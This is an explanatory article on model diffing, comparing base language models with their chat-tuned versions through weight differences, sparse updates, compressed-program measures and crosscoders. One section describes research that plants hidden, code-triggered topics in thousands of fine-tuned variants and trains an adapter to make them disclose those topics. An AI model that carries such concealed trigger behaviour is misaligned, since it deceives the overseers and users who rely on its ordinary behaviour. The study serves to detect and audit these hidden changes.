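# Model diffing between base language models and their chat-tuned versions

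## Base models, chat models and three accounts of what tuning changes

Model diffing is the study of how further training changes the inside of a neural network. Researchers run the versions from before and after that training on the same text and compare their weights or internal states instead of only their answers. A common pair is a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the chat model a developer makes from it. Papers also call the chat model an instruct or post-trained model.

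Given the question "When were you scared?", a base model continues the text with something plausible for a document, such as somebody's anecdote or the next question of an interview. A chat model will often reply that, as an AI, it does not get scared. The answers alone do not show how much the models differ internally. Both might process the question in the same way until just before they answer, or the chat model might contain a concept of itself that the base model lacks.

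In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace the idea of model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity team, which described the problem in 2018. Chris Olah, a member of that team, presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. Olah also co-wrote the note, so this history is partly recollection, and the note's wording is tentative as a result.

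The safety motive borrows from software review, where engineers checking a new version of a program read only the lines that changed. An auditor might hope to review a new model in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues add that many theoretical arguments about danger concern models after fine-tuning, particularly fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the changes from fine-tuning should be fewer and easier to understand than the model as a whole, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining. Comparing the models is partly a test of whether this expectation holds.

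### From base model to chat model

Pretraining trains a model only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Chat tuning is all the training that follows, usually in several stages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The developer collects example dialogues and trains the model to imitate the assistant's replies by predicting them token by token. Preference training comes next and uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward answers that this network scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers without a second network, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. Many recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable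 rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Tulu's developers, who built this family of chat models on the base model Llama 3.1 8B, released a checkpoint after each of the SFT, DPO and RLVR stages, so researchers can investigate at which stage a change appeared.

A dialogue also has to become a single string before a model can process it, so developers mark the turns with template tokens. In Google's Gemma 2, one token opens the user's turn before the example question, another closes it after the question, and a further token opens the model's turn. These tokens can have almost no meaning for the base model. When Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model in *LIMA*, they added a new end-of-turn token so that it would carry no meaning from pretraining.

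### What researchers look at inside

Inside a transformer, the architecture of all the models discussed here, each token of "When were you scared?" gets its own vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer takes its input from this vector, computes something, and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream:

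$$h^{(L)} = \text{token embedding} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{output of layer } l$$

Attention, one of the two parts of a layer, moves information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "scared" can encode the fact that the sentence is about "you". After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

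The individual numbers in these vectors and the individual neurons are poor units for comparison. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that any one vector is a sum of a few such directions. A feature is one learned direction of this kind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each vector as

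$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j(h)\, d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f_j(h)$ is how strongly it is active, $b$ is a constant, and training keeps most of the $f_j$ at zero. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Researchers label a feature afterwards, by reading the texts that activate it.

In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, Minder and colleagues found a feature that fits the example. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models. The feature's activation peaks at 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and at 15.7 on "When are people scared?" Both questions mention fear, so the feature seems to track something else. Minder and colleagues interpret it as a response to questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences, especially the model's own, and the contrast between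 the two questions supports this interpretation.

To build a probe, a researcher first picks a concept, such as "this question is about the model itself", then collects labelled examples and fits a simple classifier to the activations $h$. The classifier is often a logistic regression, $P(\text{yes}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. If it classifies new examples well, the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may not use it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, probed six base models and their chat versions on whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The probes separated the two classes well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

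Researchers test whether a model uses the information in its activations by changing them. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, a researcher could add the personal-question direction to "When are people scared?" and check whether the model replies about itself. Patching replaces whole internal states. A researcher can run both models on "When were you scared?", replace the chat model's middle-layer states with the base model's, and let the chat model's remaining layers finish the computation.

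Such experiments need a measure of how far the output has moved, and the usual choice is the KL divergence between two next-token distributions:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The intact chat model ($Q$) gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the patched model ($P$) gives them 50% each. The divergence is then about 0.51 with natural logarithms, compared with zero for identical distributions.

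### Three accounts

On the output-filter account, chat tuning leaves the model's concepts unchanged and changes only the last steps that turn them into words. The base and chat models would represent "When were you scared?" with the same features at about the same strength through most of the network, and the probability would shift from the anecdote to the disclaimer only near the end.

The selection account puts the change earlier. Pretraining text contains interviews with frightened people and stories in which someone asks a robot about its feelings, so the base model plausibly has features for both. Chat tuning would then mainly change when these features activate, for instance by linking the features for the robot's side of the conversation to the marker that opens the model's turn.

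On the reorganized-concept account, tuning changes the concepts themselves, especially those of the assistant and its values. The chat model's feature for questions about its own experience would have no real counterpart in the base model, or a feature the base model already had would point in a new direction and have different effects.

| | Output filter | Selection | Reorganized concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
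| Depth of the change | last layers | early or middle layers, where context determines which features become active | wherever the model builds the concept, probably the middle layers |
| Token positions | where the model produces the answer | template tokens and other cues that a conversation is under way | wherever the concept comes up, including ordinary text |
| Features | the same, equally active until late | the same, active in new contexts | new ones, or old ones with changed directions |
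| Late chat layers on the base model's earlier states | work about as well as on the chat model's | lose much of their effect | lose much of their effect |

The accounts are not exclusive. One model could fit the output-filter account in its tone and the reorganized-concept account in what it refuses.

The bottom row of the table shows the cleanest test of the output-filter account, which *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) reports for five pairs of base and chat models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The experiment finds the first point at which the two models prefer different next tokens and measures the margin, which is the logit of the chat model's token minus that of the base model's. It then replaces the base model's late layers with the chat model's. This raises the margin by an average of 2.439 logits when the late layers receive the chat model's earlier states, but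 by only 0.759 when they receive the base model's. A little under a third of the effect therefore remains with the base model's states, whereas a pure output filter should have kept nearly all of it.

Fine-tuned late layers can also work on the base model's states, however. In OpenMath2, a mathematics model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the late layers moved the margin by 3.43 logits on the base model's states and by 3.28 on OpenMath2's own. The chat models depend on their own earlier computation in a way that this fine-tune does not. The test covers only selected tokens and uses hybrid networks that never run in practice, so it measures local dependence between layers, not the total effect of chat tuning.

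The same test cannot distinguish selection from reorganized concepts, since both predict the loss. Token positions provide only limited evidence. Minder and colleagues report that 40% of the features that seemed unique to the chat model were active mainly on template tokens. This fits selection by conversational cues, but a rebuilt concept of the assistant could just as well be active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

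The comparison between the accounts depends heavily on whether features are new or reused, which is also the hardest prediction to check. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a feature that chat tuning created from an old one that has become active in different places. Lindsey and colleagues met a related problem with shared features when they compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Nearly all of these features pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the directions matched poorly or were opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the chat model uses an old concept "in a new way" in these cases, but they did not investigate further.

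### How much was added, and where it acts

People often claim both that chat tuning adds a thin wrapper and that it acts as an output filter. A thin wrapper is a small learned addition that leaves the pretrained abilities intact and changes how or when the model uses them. The first claim is about how much tuning changes the model and the second is about where, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

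The best-known claim about how much tuning changes is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in the LIMA paper. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their word for chat tuning, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model. To test this, they trained LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 selected prompts and answers, with no preference training. Human judges compared answers to 300 test prompts and rated LIMA's as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF, in 65%.

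This is good evidence that tuning on a small amount of data can work well, at least compared with the models of April 2023. It is weaker evidence for the hypothesis. If tuning only teaches format, few examples should suffice, but they could also suffice for other reasons. *LIMA* reports behaviour and does not examine internal states. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) raises a related objection, that such studies show how much superficial methods can achieve but not how superficial alignment is. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, find the hypothesis too loosely worded to settle the dispute, and propose instead to measure the length of the shortest program that can adapt a base model to a task.

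They also sort the evidence for a small addition into three kinds: tuning on few examples, tuning few parameters, and changing only what happens when the model runs, for instance with a well-designed prompt. The prompt shows most clearly why "thin" does not mean "late". *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* describes how a few examples placed before the user's question can draw assistant-like answers from a base model without any tuning. Such a prompt is thin because it changes no weights, but it sits at the input and, through attention, can influence every layer that processes the question.

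Laubrock's experiments distinguish how much tuning changes a model from where it makes those changes. The probes suggest that tuning left the representation of the German texts largely intact, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. But the weights behind the change in the authorship answers were in the early layers of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the two models whose checkpoints Laubrock could compare stage by stage.

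## How much the weights change

A chat model usually keeps the architecture of its base model, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Subtracting them gives the weight difference, one matrix for each weight matrix in the network:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called the weight difference for a whole model a task vector, which they added to models or subtracted from them. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, cite this work as evidence that weight differences combine arithmetically in meaningful ways. Subtracting one model's weights from another's takes less compute than other comparisons because it requires no text and no run of the model, but the result is a list of billions of small numbers.

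Researchers summarize this list in a few ways. The relative size is $\|\Delta W\|_F / \|W_{\text{base}}\|_F$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The share of weights changed is the fraction of entries in $\Delta W$ that are not zero. Computing either number layer by layer shows how evenly the change spreads through the network. Rank takes a little more explanation. The singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

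$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece multiplies the input's component along the direction $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can have a rank of up to 4,096.

A low-rank difference can still redirect many inputs. Take a matrix that passes three numbers through unchanged. Suppose the first number is the strength of the signal that a chat is under way, the second is the support for answering with an anecdote, and the third is the support for a disclaimer. Later layers choose whichever of the last two is larger. Tuning then changes one weight:

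$$W_{\text{base}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0.2&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (10, 1, 0), the base matrix returns (10, 1, 0), so the anecdote scores higher than the disclaimer. The tuned matrix returns (10, 1, 2), which puts the disclaimer ahead. The same reversal happens for every input with a chat signal of 10 in which the anecdote leads by less than 2. Outside a chat, the chat signal is 0 and both matrices return the same output. The matrices differ in one of their nine weights, and the difference has rank 1 and a relative size of about 12%.

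Suppose instead that tuning adds 0.2 to each of the three diagonal entries. The difference has full rank, changes three weights and has a relative size of 20%, so it is larger by all three measures. But it only multiplies all outputs by 1.2, so the choice between anecdote and disclaimer never changes.

### Sparse updates and rounding

Much of the recent debate about weight differences is about what share of the weights changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, which it takes to include DPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning changed a similar proportion of the weights in every layer, except that the normalization weights hardly changed.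 The differences also had nearly full rank, at 99.8% of the maximum for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model after DPO.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the starting checkpoint with all the other weights frozen. After DPO, 94.0% of the weights matched those of the fully trained model, and the average test score was 41.9, compared with 40.3 for the fully trained model. They concluded that reinforcement learning works by updating a small subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model effectively unchanged.

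Several replies attribute much of this sparsity to rounding. Developers usually store and run these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Rounding to this format erases any change to a weight $w$ smaller than about $|w|/256$. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is roughly 0.00008, while a typical step of reinforcement learning moves a weight by about 0.000003. The stored value would change only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

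In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) studied five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each training step, about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same rounded value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Alibaba's larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, where more than 99.4% of the weights changed in the trainer's 32-bit copy but fewer than 1% changed in the 16-bit copy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in 32-bit numbers and got models that performed identically, but the weight updates were no longer sparse.

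These single-step figures do not carry over to a whole training run, because small steps add up in the 32-bit copy. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) estimates that a steadily drifting weight in Qwen3-1.7B crosses a rounding boundary every 50 to 200 steps. The best count for complete runs comes from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *The Path Not Taken*. They object that Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, whatever their size. Their own test in effect checks whether the stored values are identical. By this test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

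| Starting model | Further training | Weights unchanged | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | DPO | 81.4% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Tulu 3 70B after SFT | DPO | 95.2% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 base | reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | 86.0% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B base | SFT | 0.6% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B base | reinforcement learning | 79.9% | Zhu and colleagues |
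| Qwen3-14B base | SFT | 18.8% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B base | reinforcement learning | 68.3% | Zhu and colleagues |

The claim that most weights stay untouched does not hold, but there is still a gap between the two kinds of training. The gap seems to come more from the training data than from the algorithm, because training on text to which a model already assigns high probability requires less change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights in Qwen2.5-Math-7B the same. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% the same.

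Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding does not fully explain which weights change. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For any two runs, 55% to 60% of the weights in one middle layer that changed in at least one run changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Rounding may still account for some of this overlap, because small weights cross the rounding threshold more easily and all five runs began with the same small weights.

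They also compared the directions that each weight matrix amplifies most, which are those with the largest singular values. Reinforcement learning barely rotated these directions or changed their singular values. Supervised fine-tuning changed both considerably more, including in two versions of Qwen3-14B with matched mathematics scores. DPO applied to Llama 3 8B Instruct resembled reinforcement learning in this respect.

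Most chat models start with supervised fine-tuning, so their total difference from the base model is dense, and updates are sparse only in the later stages of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an exception because its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Many tiny scattered changes will usually produce a full-rank $\Delta W$, because rank counts every singular value above zero, however small. Full rank therefore doesn't show that training needed that many directions. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a better test because it learns $\Delta W$ as the product of two thin matrices, so the researcher sets the maximum rank in advance. Zhu and colleagues discuss a 2025 report by Schulman which found that LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1.

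### The matrix that produces the words

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026), a preprint from the company Mgnite, compares the network's last matrix, which produces the logits, in the base and instruct versions of two small models. If chat tuning were an output filter, this matrix would be the simplest place for it. The method lists the 20 tokens most strongly associated with each of the 30 leading singular directions.

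In Gemma 2 2B the lists are the same before and after tuning, and a score for how similar the tokens in each list are changes by less than 0.003. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions that favoured punctuation and brackets in the base model favour Turkish, Korean and English words in the instruct model. Miyashita concludes that tuning restructured the matrix in Qwen but not in Gemma.

The Gemma result counts against the most literal version of the output-filter account. Gemma 2 2B became a chat model while its final matrix apparently stayed the same, so the changes behind its new answers must be earlier in the model. They could still be in the last few layers. The result also covers only 30 of the matrix's 2,304 directions.

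The Qwen result is harder to interpret because neighbouring singular values of its matrix are close together, falling only from 22.88 to 14.31 between the second and the twentieth. When two singular values are nearly equal, a slight change in the matrix can mix or swap their directions. This is why the bound on rotation that Zhu and colleagues use divides the size of the change by the gap between singular values. The new token lists may therefore come from a small weight difference, and measuring the size of $\Delta W$ directly would help to check this. Some small models also use the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce them, so changing it affects both the first and last steps of the computation.

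Retraining only the final matrix tests more directly what a filter there could achieve. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* tried this and found that it was not enough for reasoning tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the method on Olmo3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy stayed well below what other ways of adapting the model reached, so retraining the final matrix cannot replace chat tuning, at least for mathematics.

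### How much information an adaptation needs

A difference that touches nearly every weight may still contain little information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure this information with their shortest-program method. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

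The program $P$ can use the model, but the model's weights do not count towards the program's length. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes a quantitative claim that, for many tasks that are hard without a model, a short program is enough once it has access to a pretrained one.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program for a given score, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and kept the shortest at each score. Some contain a compressed prompt, some contain the weights of a small adapter, and others contain compressed training examples and the code to fine-tune on them. Program length excludes standard software libraries. Each result is an upper bound, since a shorter program may exist.

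The training examples and recipe that produced a weight difference can be a far shorter description of it than the difference itself, even when the difference is dense and full-rank. The GSM8K training data in this study come to about 30 million bits. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, so storing even one bit per weight would take a hundred times as much space.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the measure to SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B before and after post-training. With randomly initialized weights, no program took Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. With pretrained weights, the best program reached 67.6% and took up about 5 million bits, or about 600 kilobytes. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the pretrained model's best score was 68.5%, with a program of about 3 megabytes. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with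 a program of 6.2 gigabytes. That is slightly larger than a complete copy of the model in 16-bit numbers, so this bound barely constrains how much information the task requires.

After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, brought hardly any further gain in either model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible to reach, and that post-training reduces the further information needed to reach it to very little. They note that both models' post-training included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of this reduction.

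Critics of the hypothesis point to skills that keep improving with more training. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) interpret the hypothesis as predicting that a few examples should bring a model to its best performance, and they find that many tasks take a great deal of fine-tuning or post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the claim has to include a target score. A program of only 4,358 bits brought Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. A program the size of an image file raised this to 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on it.

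This reply leaves much of the critics' case standing, because it limits the hypothesis to good performance and leaves open whether it holds for the best performance. The results for SmolLM3 also support the critics. Post-training raised its GSM8K score to 82.8%, about 24 points above anything the researchers got from the pretrained version. A better program might close that gap, but on present evidence those last points required substantial training.

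### Training a model to describe its own difference

None of these measures describes what a weight difference does. Goel and colleagues try to get that description from the model itself, using Diff Interpretation Tuning.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned 4,760 variants of an ordinary chat model. Each variant has a hidden topic, which it brings up only if the prompt opens with a particular code. One variant of Qwen3-8B, for example, answers a question about language models with comparisons to basketball players when the code begins with 432, and otherwise responds like a normal assistant. Each variant differs from the original by a rank-1 LoRA on every matrix except the embeddings.

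The next step is to train a single further adapter $A$, with rank 16, on 4,660 of the variants. The researchers load a variant $M_i$, add the adapter, and ask "What topic were you trained on?" They then adjust $A$, and nothing else, to make the correct answer $y_i$ more probable:

$$\min_A\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $\oplus$ stands for adding the adapter to the model. The weight difference is an input only as part of the network that produces the answer, and never appears in the prompt. If the training works, the same adapter should also produce correct answers when added to a variant outside the training set.

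The adapter worked on the 100 remaining variants. An AI judge scored its answers from 1 to 5, and they averaged 4.76 on Qwen3-4B. Without the adapter, the variants' answers to the same question averaged 1.21, and guessing the topic from their replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter's score hardly fell when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger. In a second experiment, the variants had learned 100 invented news stories about a single event, and a new adapter had to produce the headline. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma 3 4B.

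An adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 on the news variants of Qwen3-4B, and the news adapter scored only 1.22 on hidden topics. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, but these adapters found none of the 100 codes in any of the five models tested. The researchers suggest that working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger may be inherently harder, though they call this partly speculation.

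The method is still far from explaining what chat tuning does. It needs thousands of similar weight differences with known answers, and each difference here contained a single planted behaviour or news event, whereas chat tuning changes many things at once. The adapter also cannot compare the two versions directly because it has no access to the original model. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter responds to the changed weights or to the activations those weights produce.

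### Why a small change need not be shallow

It is tempting to infer from a small weight difference that tuning changed only the surface of the model and left its concepts alone. Part of this inference is sound. The change in a matrix's output can never exceed a fixed multiple of the input's length:

$$\|\Delta W x\| \le \sigma_{\max} \|x\|$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $\Delta W$. If this value is small enough, the layer's output barely moves. To conclude that the model as a whole barely changes, one also has to assume that later layers do not amplify the shift and that no close decision depends on it. The three-number example breaks the last assumption with a single weight.

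The hidden-topic variants show the same thing in real models. A rank-1 difference, the lowest rank a nonzero difference can have, was enough to store a topic, a trigger and the link between them. The differences extended through all the layers, so the change was not confined to the output despite its low rank in each matrix.

Even changes as small as rounding errors can alter a model's output probabilities. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* compares the trainer's 32-bit weights with the rounded 16-bit copy that generates the text. Each weight differs between the two copies by no more than a rounding error, but on mathematics problems, the log probabilities they assigned to a token came to differ by 0.10 to 0.45 on average, or a factor of about 1.1 to 1.6 in probability.

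Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well the size of a weight change predicts its side effects. They trained a small network to recognize digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Three measures of weight change accounted for between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the digit task accounted for 96%. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. They also saw large weight changes without forgetting and small ones with it. Forgetting is only one side effect, though, and the comparison of measures comes from a three-layer network.

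The even spread of changes across the layers doesn't prove that tuning changes the model deeply either. Mukherjee and colleagues found altered weights throughout the network, which fits poorly with a filter at the end, but the changes in the early layers might have little effect on the answers. Researchers also can't use the size and rank of a difference to tell the selection account from the reorganized-concept account. In the three-number example, the changed weight makes an existing disclaimer signal respond to a new context, as the selection account describes. A change of the same rank and size could instead rotate the direction that represents the disclaimer, which would change the concept itself. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to compare the two models' activations on the same text.

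## How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features for both models. Training separate sparse autoencoders on the base and chat models would instead give two dictionaries with no link between their entries, and a feature might be missing from one only because that training run happened not to learn it. Lindsey and colleagues designed the crosscoder to follow features through several layers of one network, then applied it to a pair of models by using the two models in place of two layers.

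### One set of activations, two sets of directions

The comparison starts with the same text running through both models. At each token, the researcher records the residual stream at the same layer in each, which gives two vectors, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. In Gemma 2 2B each contains 2,304 numbers. Both vectors go into one encoder, which computes a single activation for each feature $j$:

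$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + c_j\right)$$

The weights $e_j$ and the constant $c_j$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two vectors from this one sparse set of activations, each with its own directions:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

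Minder and colleagues found a personal-question feature in Gemma 2 2B that has an activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" Both sums use this activation. But they class the feature as chat-only, which by their cut-off means that its direction in the base model is at most a fifth as long as in the chat model. The activation therefore contributes much more to the rebuilt chat vector than to the rebuilt base vector.

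A crosscoder treats a feature as the same in both models if one pattern of activation fits both, even if the feature's direction differs between them. Because the encoder combines the two models' activation vectors, a feature's activation alone doesn't show which model contains the concept. The lengths of the feature's two decoder vectors, one for each model, indicate this.

### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

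Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder reconstructs each vector. The third is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to each activation rather than its square and pushes most activations to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The penalty multiplies each activation by the lengths of its directions because training could otherwise lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.

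The penalty can also combine the lengths by treating the two directions as one long vector and using its length, $\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. This might seem natural because a crosscoder for two models is close to an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two models' activation vectors joined end to end. The choice of how to combine the lengths makes a large difference to what the crosscoder finds.

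Suppose both models represent the same concept, each with a direction of length 1. One shared feature gets a penalty of 2 per unit of activation if the lengths are added, but only 1.41 with the joint length. Two separate features, one for each model, get a total penalty of 2 either way. The joint length therefore makes the penalty for a shared feature 29% lower than for two separate ones, while adding the lengths makes the two penalties equal.

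The sum also penalizes weak traces of a concept by their full length. If a chat direction has length 1, adding a base direction of length 0.1 raises the sum from 1 to 1.1, but raises the joint length only from 1 to 1.005. With the sum, training shrinks the short base direction to zero unless it improves the base reconstruction enough to outweigh the added penalty. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), a second preliminary note from Anthropic, reports that the joint length produces no exclusive features.

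The separation into shared and exclusive features comes partly from the penalty. Minder and colleagues later found that the penalty can also erase a concept's base direction even when the base model contains the concept, so some features are wrongly identified as chat-only.

### Measuring which model a feature belongs to

To sort the features, researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions. Minder and colleagues use this relative norm:

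$$\Delta(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

The score that compares the lengths of a feature's base and chat directions is 1 if the base direction has zero length, 0 if the chat direction does, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. A feature is called chat-only if it scores 0.9 or above, shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it scores 0.1 or below.

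For a feature with a length of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the fraction is 0.9 and the relative norm is ½ × 1.9 = 0.95, so the feature is chat-only. With lengths of 1.0 and 0.8, the fraction is 0.2 and the relative norm is 0.6, at the upper edge of the shared range. With lengths of 1.0 and 0.5, the relative norm is 0.75, which falls into none of the three groups.

Other work divides one length by the sum of both. On that scale, the chat model's shares in the first two examples are 0.91 and 0.56. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses the base model's share, so features exclusive to the fine-tuned model score near 0 instead of near 1. Cut-offs from different papers can't be compared until they are on the same scale.

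The lengths also depend on how large each model's activations are. Minder and colleagues found that activations were larger in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base version, which shifted the whole distribution of relative norms towards the chat side. A value slightly above 0.5 may therefore reflect the chat model's generally larger activations rather than anything about the particular concept.

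### The first comparison, on Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features formed three distinct clusters by relative norm: those exclusive to the base model, those exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and those shared by both. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, together about 1% of the dictionary.

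Exclusive features in a middle layer are evidence against the output-filter account if enough of them are genuine. Their small number fits the expectation that tuning changes little, but it is only a count of dictionary entries at one layer. A few features could have a large effect on behaviour, and the crosscoder could miss other changes.

Lindsey and colleagues highlighted a few features from each model. The base model's examples represent conversations between a human and an assistant that conflict with how Claude is trained to behave. One is active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. It makes sense for a base model to have such a feature, since it has to predict many kinds of dialogue, while Claude's later training favours one kind of assistant.

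They warn that these features are cherry-picked and that most of the exclusive features are not immediately interpretable. When they looked at which features were active on tokens of interest, they often found clear ones. The crosscoder is therefore useful for investigating a specific prompt, but it doesn't provide the complete, readable list of changes an auditor would want.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for the reason in smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. They compared a base model with a helpful-only version, which was trained to assist users but not given the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several apparently unrelated contexts.

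In crosscoders trained on real models, features exclusive to one model were active more often than shared features. To find out why, researchers trained crosscoders on artificial activations built from known features. With 450 true features and room for 4,096 in the dictionary, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 700 true features and room for only 1,024, the exclusive features were again active more often.

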